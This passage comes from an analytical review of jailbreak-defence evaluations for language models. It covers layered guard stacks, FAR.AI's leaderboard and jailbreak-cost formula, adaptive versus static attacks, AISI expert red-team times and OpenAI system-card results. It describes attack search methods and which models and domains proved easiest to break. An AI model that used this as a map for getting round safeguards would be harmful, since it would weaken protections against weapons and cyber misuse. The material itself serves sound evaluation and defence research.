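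The control may also explain much of the gap between predicted and measured protection. With the bare model's 74% for both miss rates and 0.62 for the correlation, the two-layer formula gives about 67%. A tester who attacked the bare model twice, and counted only the goals achieved both times, would therefore predict 67% for a system that lets through 74%. This gap of seven points arises with no layers present, and the gaps for the four real pairs were between 6.7 and 8.7 points.

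Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between layers. For the pairs, luck in the search seems to explain it equally well, because a goal counts as protected if the search happens to miss it against either layer. The more layers a tester combines in this way, the more goals are counted as protected by chance. If luck is the main cause, testers could narrow the gap by attacking each layer several times and counting a goal as achieved if any run succeeds. Layers clearly do interact in their false refusals, though, since 23 harmless requests went unanswered only when all seven layers ran together.

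### Other combinations

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, got much more encouraging results. They tested 19 attacks and 15 defences, looking for combinations of defences that reduce successful attacks without making the model much less useful. Their strongest recommended stack has two input classifiers, a step that modifies the request, and three output classifiers. It cut attack success by an average of 97% on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Two small input classifiers alone cut it by 87%. On two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the recommended stacks cut attack success by 85% to 100% and rejected 1% to 8% of harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones.

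These results are more consistent with the seven-layer experiment than they seem. Luo and Han's stacks consist mostly of guard models, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model alone cut the long search's success by 96%. Luo and Han also chose their attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, and they acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at particular defences. The short search shows how much missing such attacks can matter.

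Their figures also show how quickly extra classifiers stop helping. Three of the output classifiers cut attack success by 67%, 71% and 67% separately. If their effects multiplied, the three together would cut it by about 97%. They cut it by 87%, and a fourth added less than one point. (The multiplication is rough, because each figure is an average over five attacks.)

Yang quantifies this for the gates that check an AI agent's actions by calculating how many independent layers would give the same protection as the real ones. For example, two language models that each miss 10.5% of dangerous actions, with 5.2% missed by both, are equivalent to *n* independent layers, where 0.105^*n* = 0.052, so *n* is about 1.3. Across all the pairs Yang tested, two language models were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, while a language model and a set of fixed rules were equivalent to between 1.8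 and 2.1.

A layer can score high on this measure and still perform poorly. The fixed rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in a collection about cloud systems, which they weren't written to cover. On another team's collection of risky code, every gate missed most of the cases, and pairing rules with a language model was only about halfway from complete overlap to independence.

The scores also depend on whether a request for human review counts as catching a dangerous action. One of Yang's language models often requested review instead of blocking an action. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if those requests count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. Switching between the two rules reversed five of the study's conclusions. The right rule depends on whether someone is actually there to review the actions, which an outsider testing a commercial product usually can't find out.

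Sometimes one layer makes the others almost irrelevant. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of whether attackers could make a model leak planted secrets. An output filter alone prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks. Without the filter, a stack of several defences that relied on the model's own behaviour still leaked, but its worst leak scored 0.10 for severity, compared with 0.9 or more for the worst leak from each of those defences alone. The filter's perfect record probably won't transfer to misuse in general, because dangerous advice is much harder to define than a planted secret.

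The same tests show that stopping an evaluation early can understate how often and how severely a defence leaks. One defence leaked in 0.4% of attempts over 25 rounds of attack and in 3.8% over 277 rounds, and the severity of its worst leak rose from 0.05 to 0.95.

### What carries over to commercial systems

Very few of the numbers from these experiments apply to deployed systems, because Vicuna and Llama-2 are small models from 2023 and the layers around them are mostly research prototypes. When Luo and Han tried their attacks on the most advanced commercial models, almost nothing succeeded, so they had no baseline for measuring improvement. They tested weaker models instead. They also worried that stricter filters on flagged accounts would make runs hard to compare.

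The attacker in the seven-layer experiment had advantages that a customer lacks. The long search could use the probabilities that the model assigned to its next words, and it could try as many prompts as its budget allowed. At 720 candidates per goal, a list of 100 goals takes about 72,000 attempts. On a commercial service, each attempt would be a request that the company could see, and it would probably ban the account before the search finished. The experiment had no accounts, rate limits or bans, so it did not measure how much these would have slowed the attack.

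In other ways the attacker was weak. Each attack was a single message, and no skilled person was involved. Alotaibi and Ahmed say their work doesn't establish the same pattern for the largest models, commercial stacks or longer conversations. Some of these differences would raise the figures and others would lower them, so neither the 57% nor the 3% can be adjusted into an estimate for a commercial product.

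A more basic obstacle to repeating the experiment on a good stack is that the method works best on stacks too weak to rely on. If a layer never fails, its failures can't be correlated with anything. This problem had already begun to appear on Llama-2, where the guard model let through about 1% of attacks and the comparison between all seven layers and their parts became uninformative.

The lessons about how to test seem more likely to carry over. Testers need to attack the whole stack, use more than one kind of attacker, and test the bare model on the same goals for comparison. Each of these practices would have changed a conclusion in the experiments above, for reasons that aren't specific to small models.

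Testers also need to know which model they are testing. Yang requested a particular version of one commercial model and recorded which version answered each call. A different version answered 50 of the 112 batches, and in 36 of those the substitution was visible only in that record.

### Finding the layer that failed

Component tests are still the way to find out which layer failed. Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts from their searches and sent every one to each layer. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none, the token check blocked 7, the middle probe 30 and the guard model 786. A developer would know from these counts which layers to repair or remove, and producing them takes much less work than running a new attack on every combination of layers.

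Counting blocked prompts can also mislead, unless the tester sends the same prompts to the model on its own. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but the model would have refused nearly all of those anyway. The token check blocked only 295 prompts, but it stopped more of the ones that would have worked.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured what share of a system's refusals came from its guard model. When their guard blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the main model never receives the request, so the researchers could count the two models' refusals separately. Out of 100 disguised harmful requests, the guard blocked 28 to 30 and the main model refused another 34 to 44. The guard therefore produced less than half of the refusals, although a results table would normally credit it with all of them.

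The guard blocked none of the requests that came through a channel it doesn't read, and every refusal came from the model. When the researchers gave the guard the original, undisguised requests, it blocked 98 out of 100. No deployed guard would have that information, but Zhang and colleagues found published test code that supplies it, apparently by accident. A component test run with such code would make the guard look nearly perfect.

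Knowing whether the guard or the model refused a request matters most when a company changes the model behind the guard. In one comparison, one system refused all 100 harmful requests and another refused 91, so they looked about equally safe. The first system's guard had produced 99 of its refusals, while the second system's guard had produced none. With a different model, which answered many such requests when undefended, attacks succeeded 2% of the time against the first guard and about 60% of the time against text-only guards like the second, the same as with no guard.

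Whoever runs the system can read this count directly from the logs. Zhang and colleagues describe getting it from outside as a research problem in its own right.

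## Tests through the public interface and the price of a jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, sent harmful requests, disguised in many ways, to the flagship models of four companies through their APIs and counted the harmful answers. From the results, it estimated that finding a jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain costs about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

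The difference between those two models seems real. The dollar figures are much less reliable, and the $14,000 doesn't follow from the formula FAR.AI published.

### 1,500 attacks on four models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI built its attacks from 67 techniques, most adapted from published papers, public code and online forums. There are more than 100 million valid ways to combine these techniques. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 based on what tends to work. Each combination is a template that an attacker can fill with one harmful request after another.

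The team tested the templates on 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions that outside experts had reviewed, chosen because the answers would be dangerous whatever the stated reason for asking. The other half stated a harmful purpose openly. Without a jailbreak, the models gave almost no harmful answers. The team asked each question ten times, and Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the 360, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to one each, and Fable 5 to none.

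Trying every template on every goal would have taken more than two million attempts across the four models. The team used a three-stage funnel instead, and scored each template separately for each model and domain:

| Stage | Goals in the domain | Success rate needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

The funnel discards few good templates, since one with a 75% success rate has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage. FAR.AI counts a template as a universal jailbreak if it passes the last stage in at least one domain. This definition is much looser than Clymer and colleagues', which requires a method to work on any question.

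| Model | Found by random search (of 1,000) | Found among the expert's choices (of 500) | Average cost per jailbreak in random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |

Against the weaker models, the expert's templates succeeded much more often than random ones. On Grok, 77% of the expert's templates were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 2%. But the expert's templates did best in the same domains as the random ones, with a correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains. Random search therefore seems to be a good way to find the domains where a model is weak, though it gives a poor estimate of how weak the model is.

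Random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology for any of the four models. The expert had found ten for Grok 4.3 but found none for its successor, Grok 4.5, which did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other domains. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview by The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave suggests that companies began with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it. He adds that the line between harmful and harmless questions is also clearer in biology than in chemistry.

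The API's response partly shows which layer blocked a request, because a rejection before the model answers looks different from a refusal written by the model. When the team sent harmful requests without a jailbreak, Fable 5's API rejected all of them before the model answered. GPT-5.6 Sol's API rejected most biological and cyber requests this way, but at most 20% in the other three domains. Since none of the templates was universal in those three domains either, Sol's protection there probably came mostly from refusal training or from checks on the answer.

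### How FAR.AI calculates the price

The $58 is an average, FAR.AI's spending on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. It found 63 jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini, so the averages imply that it spent roughly $3,650 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first one in a particular domain. Their imaginary attacker takes templates from the pool in random order, tests each one briefly, tests the promising ones thoroughly, and stops at the first that passes. The estimate has five ingredients:

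1. The price per attempt, *c*, is the average API charge for sending a request and getting an answer.
2. To screen a template, the attacker tries it on 8 requests and drops it unless at least 4 of them work.
3. To confirm a template that survives, the attacker sends 95 more requests, which makes 103 in all, and checks that at least 75% work. If a share *s* of templates survives the screen, the average template takes 8 + 95*s* attempts.
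4. If the pool holds *N* templates and *W* of them would pass both tests, the attacker goes through *N*/*W* templates on average before finding one. (*W* is really a sum of probabilities, because a borderline template may pass or fail by luck.)
5. A correction for near-duplicates, *D*, raises the price if the working templates are variations on one idea.

Multiplying these together gives the price:

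cost = *c* × (8 + 95*s*) × *N*/*W* × *D*

Screening saves the attacker money mostly by dropping bad templates early. Suppose a pool has 1,000 templates and each attempt costs 10 cents. If 100 templates pass the screen, the average template takes 8 screening attempts and 9.5 confirmation attempts, or $1.75. If 20 of those 100 also pass confirmation, the attacker tries 50 templates on average to find one that passes both, at a cost of $87.50. Without the screen, each template would take all 103 attempts and cost $10.30, for a total of $515.

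The number 103 comes from a standard calculation of sample size. Timm and colleagues want at most a 5% chance of accepting a template whose true success rate is only 75%, and at least an 80% chance of accepting one whose true rate is 85%. The sample size needed is:

((1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10)² ≈ 102.6

However, the pass mark is lower than this reasoning requires. Keeping wrong acceptances to 5% would take about 85 successes out of 103, but the formula requires only 78. A template with a true success rate of 75% reaches that mark nearly half the time. The formula also marks down templates with middling success rates before this test, which lowers the chance to a little over a third, still far above 5%.

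The correction for near-duplicates depends on the techniques that each pair of templates has in common. *D* is 1 if the working templates share nothing that sets them apart from the rest of the pool. If the 20 working templates in the example form ten pairs, with identical techniques within each pair, *D* is 2 and the price doubles to $175.

Timm and colleagues reason that a model with ten different weaknesses is more exposed than one with ten versions of the same weakness. That makes sense if the company may soon patch the weakness. But it overstates the price of a jailbreak for the attacker in their own model, who draws templates at random and finds one of 20 working templates just as quickly whether or not they resemble one another.

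### When a search finds nothing

If no template works, *W* is zero and the formula has no answer, so FAR.AI reports a lower bound using a well-known statistical rule.

If a share *p* of the templates in a pool works, the chance that *n* random templates all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So a tester who sees no successes in *n* independent trials can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. For FAR.AI's 1,000 random templates, the limit is 0.3%, and an attacker drawing from the same pool would need to try at least 333 templates on average to find one that works.

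This limit still leaves room for many jailbreaks. The pool has more than 100 million combinations, so if 0.3% of them worked, there would be at least 300,000 jailbreaks, and a search of 1,000 combinations could miss them all. The limit also covers only templates made from these 67 techniques, so an attacker with a different technique could succeed on the first try.

It is also a limit on the average cost. Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker "will have to spend at least" the amount they give, but a lucky attacker could spend less. If 0.3% of templates work, an attacker has about a 26% chance of finding a working one among the first 100, for less than a third of the average cost.

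The bigger problem is that Timm and colleagues give the same figure, more than $14,200, for every model and domain in which they found nothing. They also give it for two attackers, one who screens templates and one who puts each template through the full 103 attempts. By their formula, these figures should differ a great deal.

In the example where attempts cost 10 cents, an attacker who skips the screen would pay at least $10.30 × 333, or about $3,400. An attacker who screens and finds that almost nothing passes would pay at least $0.80 × 333, or about $270. The floor should also depend on each company's prices. FAR.AI spent about $3,650 on at least 40,000 attempts against Grok, or no more than about 9 cents each. At that price, the floor for Grok's empty biology result is about $3,000 without screening and roughly $240 with it, or somewhat more if many templates pass the screen.

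The attacker who screens would face a floor of $14,200 only if each attempt cost more than $5 or many templates passed the screen. When Timm and colleagues varied the length of the screen from 0 to 30 requests, the floor stayed between $13,900 and $14,200, although under the formula it should have changed by a large factor. They seem to have applied the same ceiling to every empty result.

The count of zero doesn't depend on any of this. If at most 0.3% of the random templates work on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then at least 20 times as many work on Grok (6.3%) and at least six times as many on Gemini. These differences are large but well short of the "hundredfold" spread in cost that FAR.AI advertises, which relies on the $14,200 figure.

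### What the price leaves out

The price covers only API charges. It leaves out the attacker's time, the accounts a company might ban, and the cost of building a toolkit like FAR.AI's, which includes hundreds of vetted test questions and an automatic grader. FAR.AI acknowledges in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the figures show how hard an attack is to find and are "not a price anyone would pay on a market".

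In some ways the price overstates what a real attacker would have to spend. An attacker has little reason to run 103 tests, and would probably start using a template as soon as it had worked a few times. An attacker with only one question doesn't need a universal jailbreak. And someone with the skill of FAR.AI's red-teamer would need only one or two tries to find a universal jailbreak for Grok, so most of the effort would go into acquiring that skill.

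The amounts also vary with the method of calculation. These are the estimates from the formula for an attacker who screens:

| Model | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | $136 | $164 | $206 | None found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | $393 | $316 | $581 | None found |

By this calculation, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok has universal jailbreaks. But when FAR.AI divided its spending by the number of jailbreaks found, cyber was Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. A government deciding which of Grok's safeguards most need attention would get opposite answers from the two methods.

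FAR.AI's announcement also overstates what $58 buys, describing it as enough for an attack that worked "across every domain we tested". In the technical report, $58 buys a template that works in at least one domain, and neither search found a universal template for Grok 4.5 in biology.

Timm and colleagues respond to doubts about the amounts by arguing that the ranking stays the same whatever settings they choose. When they changed only the screening step, the median price across the five domains ranged from $120 to $925 for Grok and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini. Grok was cheaper every time, and they found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol under any setting. This is a good defence of the ranking, but it doesn't show whether $58 is the right order of magnitude, and it can't rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol because neither had a universal jailbreak to price.

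In one of these checks, Timm and colleagues raised the success rate that a jailbreak needs in order to count as universal, and the price unexpectedly fell. In the formula, a higher threshold requires fewer confirmation tests, about 25 at a threshold of 90% compared with 103 at 75%. This saving outweighs the cost of the extra searching needed to find a more reliable jailbreak. The cost of confirming a jailbreak statistically is evidently a large part of the price.

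### Errors in grading

All of these results depend on judging whether an answer was harmful. FAR.AI had a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, score each answer on whether it complied with the request, whether it was relevant to the attacker's goal, and how much of a checklist of specific harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three. None of the three scores measures whether the content is correct.

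Members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 answers by hand. They found that the automatic grader had flagged 2.3% of the answers that weren't jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were.

False alarms at that rate can't explain the results for Grok and Gemini, because a template that never worked would score about 2%, nowhere near 75%. The missed jailbreaks matter more. If the grader misses a quarter of the harmful answers, even a perfect template will score only about 75%:

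| Domain | Jailbreaks the grader missed | Expected score of a template that always works |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 11.4% | 89% |
| Chemical | 19.0% | 81% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 22.9% | 77% |
| Explosives | 26.9% | 73% |
| Biological | 33.3% | 67% |

Taken literally, this would make universal jailbreaks very rare in explosives and biology, however weak the safeguards, but FAR.AI found them in explosives for both Grok and Gemini, and in biology for Grok 4.3. The grader must therefore miss a smaller share of the answers that the best templates produce, perhaps because these are fuller and easier to recognise. The error rates are also rough. The biology rate, based on 60 jailbreaks, could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 46%.

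The grader may have missed some biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini, but that probably isn't the main reason random search found none. Gemini's API rejected 97% to 100% of plain biological requests before the model answered, compared with at most 3% in any other domain. A difference that large suggests that Google protected biology more heavily than other domains.

Timm and colleagues argue that grading errors don't affect comparisons between models, since the grader missed about the same share of jailbreaks for Gemini (24.7%) as for Grok 4.3 (23.0%). They couldn't calculate this share for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because the red team read 100 answers from each of two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no jailbreaks. By the 3/*n* rule, though, fewer than about 3% of each model's answers in that test were jailbreaks. Unless the newer models are much weaker,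 the grader is unlikely to have reported zero universal jailbreaks when there were many.

### Attacks that adapt to the answers

FAR.AI's templates are static, so the attacker writes the prompt in advance and doesn't revise it after a refusal. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker does revise the prompt, because running them against every goal would have cost too much. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, so the omission matters most for the two models that performed best.

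In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, Franco (2026) tested both kinds of attack on Anthropic's models without a human expert. The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud and hate speech to cybersecurity. Franco first tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, then added Fable 5.1 some months later. An uncensored open model wrote the attacks, and an answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five other models judged it harmful.

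| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| A single persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Static templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

The gap between adaptive and static attacks is smaller than it looks, because an attempt means something different in each row. An adaptive attempt is a whole search on one request, while each of the six static templates counts as a separate attempt. If every template success was on a different request, the templates worked on about 1% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. Adaptive search still got harmful answers to at least eight times as many requests on Opus 4.8 and 23 times as many on Fable 5, usually within one or two rounds of revision.

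These results are compatible with FAR.AI's zeros because FAR.AI looked for a template that works on 75% of a domain, while Franco counted single requests. On cybersecurity requests, one of Franco's adaptive attacks succeeded 18.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, a model for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in any domain. A model can therefore get a perfect score on the leaderboard and still help with nearly one in five cyber requests under automated attack. On the same requests, adaptive search succeeded against Fable 5 only 0.6% of the time, and persuasive rewording never succeeded.

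Franco and FAR.AI would interpret a blocked request differently. Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of the attempts in Franco's adaptive searches and persuasive rewordings, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a response, adaptive search succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that Fable 5's apparent advantage against adaptive search comes mostly from answering less often.

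For someone measuring the safeguard stack, though, a harmful request that gets no answer is a success for the safeguards. Franco's adjusted figures help show how the model behaves once a request gets through, but the unadjusted figures are closer to what an attacker would experience. Even these may not match Anthropic's own products, because Franco reached the models through a hosted gateway and warns that the study doesn't model production safeguards such as output filters and monitoring.

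The results also depend on how answers are judged. The combined success rate of adaptive search and persuasive rewording on Opus 4.8 would be 10.4% if one vote out of five were enough, and 1.4% if all five judges had to agree. Fable 5 was strongest under every rule, but Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 swapped places when one or two votes were enough. The panel also saw only answers that an initial grader had flagged, so it could remove false alarms but couldn't recover anything that grader had missed.

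Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three but the weakest under the four-vote rule. Franco used a newer attacking model against it, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a good score for one version will carry over to the next.

Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a report by a company that sells security products, found similar gaps between simple and persistent attacks. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 2% of single messages and 11% of longer conversations, and attacks on GPT-5.4 in 3% and 25%. But the three Amazon models in the study resisted attacks better in the longer conversations, so one can't estimate an adaptive result by multiplying a static one by a fixed factor.

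A model's settings can matter as much as the type of attack. Cisco found that turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut the success rate of attacks using longer conversations by 45 percentage points. FAR.AI ran most of its tests with reasoning set high, so its results may overstate the protection at lower reasoning settings.

### The Minimal Standard

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 covers help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It requires safeguards that prevent any known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques from reliably eliciting such help. Timm and colleagues argue that companies can meet this standard with defences that others have already published and deployed, such as independent filters on inputs and outputs and monitors that read the model's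 reasoning.

Failing the standard is strong evidence of a problem, because one working template shows that a gap exists. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show that a company can defend against the same templates. Passing shows much less, because the test uses a sample of static templates and leaves out adaptive attacks. Gleave thinks a determined expert could break the strongest systems in weeks, and Davies says in *State of Jailbreaks* that experts at AISI had broken every system they tested. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

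The standard may also become easier to pass without models becoming much safer. FAR.AI was right to give the companies its unredacted findings so that they could improve their defences. But a company that trains its classifiers on these particular techniques could do well in the next round while remaining vulnerable to others. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change, and will probably have to do so often.

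Neither the leaderboard nor the price measures false refusals. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a biology question and switched to a weaker model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that accounts for false refusals by combining the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. It tests closed models through the companies' own APIs, as FAR.AI did. The index gives the first share more weight, so a cautious model can still outscore a less cautious one.

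All four companies have released newer models since FAR.AI's tests. For some of these, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt at a jailbreak will succeed:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts at biological misuse would succeed is about 45% against GPT-6.2 Astra and about 72% against Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan counts any break, while FAR.AI counts only templates that work on most of a domain, so Gray Swan's figures can't show whether Google has closed the gap that FAR.AI found.

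Results can also go out of date while the model's name stays the same. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests with 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Most models' scores barely changed between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%.

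## Expert red teams with extra access

FAR.AI tried 1,500 attack templates on GPT-5.6 Sol, and none was a universal jailbreak. Experts at AISI attacked the same model's safeguards and found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. They could revise an attack after each failure, and OpenAI gave them information that customers never see.

Tests like AISI's are probably the best evidence of what a skilled and patient attacker can do. They are hard to interpret because the results depend on who the testers are, what access they have and how success is defined, as well as on the safeguards.

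### What an expert hour measures

AISI mainly measures how long an expert red-teamer takes to find a universal jailbreak. The attackers are members of its own red team, which had practised on the leading companies' models for about two years when AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out in December 2025.

The institute's definition doesn't specify when timing starts, but it evidently excludes the time the expert spent learning what they already know. One of the published times is ten minutes, in which the expert found and applied an attack that was already public. Inventing that attack may have taken days. An expert time therefore depends on the test date and the expert's existing knowledge as well as on the system.

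For one comparison, AISI counts an attack as successful if it makes the model comply with a high proportion of harmful requests that the developer trained it not to answer. For another, the attack must extract information about as accurate as a similarly capable model would give without safeguards. The second condition is stricter because a model can comply and still get the answer wrong. AISI warns that compliance doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

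Teams define a "universal" attack differently. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from a group at Anthropic, counted an attack as a full success only if it got answers to all eight target questions, each about as detailed as an undefended model's. A FAR.AI template that works on 75% of requests would do this only about 10% of the time with one try at each question (0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10). An attacker who could retry the failed questions would do better, but the two definitions still differ greatly.

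Whether an attack counts as successful also depends on what the safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic has published a list of the cyber harms that Claude Fable 5's classifiers are and aren't designed to prevent, along with an early draft of a jailbreak severity scale. Without such a list, a tester who extracts a worrying answer can't tell whether a classifier failed or the company had decided to allow that answer.

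### Ten minutes and seven hours

By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. The times varied enormously. Davies, whose team at AISI does this work, has given some further figures:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
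| One system, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | About 5 hours | About 30 |
| Recent systems from different companies | 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |

The top row, AISI's best-known result, seems to show real progress, but the middle row shows that the progress was narrow. In the top row, the expert broke the older system with the public attack and had to develop a new attack for the newer one. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours. In the middle row, changing the subject of the request, with the same model and safeguards, made nearly as much difference as the six months did. Someone who tested the well-defended system only on biology would have greatly overestimated its safeguards.

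Each ratio also seems to rest on very few attacks, and the time to a first success depends a lot on luck. If an expert is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any minute of searching, and two systems are equally strong, the chance that one takes at least *r* times as long to jailbreak as the other is 2/(1 + *r*). That is about 5% for a ratio of 40 and 18% for a ratio of 10. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the top row, especially since the public attack would presumably have worked on the older system every time. A single pair of tests with a ratio of 10 would be much weaker evidence of a real difference. Davies calls the hours "a pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

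AISI tested whether more capable models are harder to fool, using data from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI agents. It compared the average success rate of the attacks on each model with the model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The R² was 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies sees a slight upward trend, but it is far smaller than the 40-fold difference in the table, which he attributes to companies' investment in classifiers and extra training. The competition measured success rates against agents, not hours to a universal jailbreak, so it is only indirect evidence about the systems in the table. The result does fit the difference between subjects, because a model is equally capable whether the question is about biology or something else, and only the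 effort put into the safeguards differs.

AISI found that models with public weights were much faster to break than well-defended closed models. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove the refusal training and run the model without the classifiers, and the developer can't patch a copy it doesn't host.

Davies also reports that the attackers have improved every time the defenders have, which makes it hard to compare hours from different years. If the team had become twice as fast by 2026, a system that took it seven hours that year would have taken it fourteen in 2025. The safeguards could therefore have doubled in strength while the team's time stayed the same.

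### GPT-5.6 and a jailbreak in every round

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) briefly describes AISI's work. AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the system in response, and AISI attacked it again. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round up to the card's publication. Some of them let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. The jailbreaks were "often developed within hours" and appeared to leave the model as capable as before on public tests of offensive security.

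OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI expects further testing to turn up similar ones. The card doesn't say how long each round took. An increase from two hours for the first jailbreak to twenty for the last, for example, would suggest that the fixes were making new jailbreaks harder to find, rather than only blocking the ones already reported.

OpenAI reasons that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so a jailbreak has to keep working throughout. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, a single block ends it, and the steps are independent. An attacker who gets past the safeguards on 99% of steps will finish about 13% of tasks. At 99.9%, the attacker will finish about 82%.

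OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks shows the same effect. The search used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, counted in hours of work by Nvidia's A100 chip. OpenAI then tried the best universal jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can each require hundreds of actions:

| GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Without the jailbreak, as a baseline | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
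| With the jailbreak, blocking on, before fixes | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking on, after fixes | 0% |

The top two rows check whether the jailbreak itself made the model's answers worse, a useful test that many red-team reports lack. Some jailbreaks confuse the model so much that its answers become useless, but this one barely reduced their quality, so the drop to 10% is due to the safeguards. The 0% is for one attack that OpenAI had already studied and defended against, so it doesn't measure how well the stack would stop a new one.

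OpenAI also hired four private red-teaming organisations, which tested for more than a month from 3 June. It reports that it fixed everything they found before launch, but does not say how many jailbreaks they found.

The difference between subjects that Davies described in 2025 also appears in OpenAI's component tests. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological cases it should have flagged and 80.6% of the cyber ones. The jailbreaks that OpenAI attributes to AISI are all in the cyber domain. OpenAI also reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Experts can still break safeguards within hours, even when those safeguards block far more activity than earlier ones did.

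### GPT-6 Astra and the models after it

The next system card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), reports that four private red-teaming organisations with grey-box access found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks also failed to produce a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, a benchmark OpenAI uses to test exploit development.

OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added defences against them. Those searches used the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and the internal safeguard policies. The private teams were told which stage of the stack had blocked them. The criteria were also demanding, since OpenAI looks at whether an attack gets the model to do more of what the policy forbids and then at how much the attack weakens the model. An attack that produced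 some harmful help but badly impaired the model might not have counted. The card doesn't list how many hours the four teams spent, so their result can't be used to estimate the minimum effort an attack would take.

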